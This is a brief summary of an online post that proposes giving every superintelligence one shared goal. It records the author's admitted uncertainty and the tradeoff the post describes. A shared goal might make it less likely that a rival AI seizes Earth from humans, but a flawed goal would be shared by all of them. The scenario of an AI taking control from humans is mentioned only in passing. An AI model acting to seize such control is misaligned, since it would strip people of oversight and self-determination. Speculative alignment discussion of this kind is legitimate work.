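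The online post *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes a single goal for all superintelligences. Its author, who is not a professional safety researcher, acknowledges that the idea could be entirely wrong. A shared goal would make it less likely that a rival AI would take Earth from humans, but if the goal had a flaw, every superintelligence would share it.
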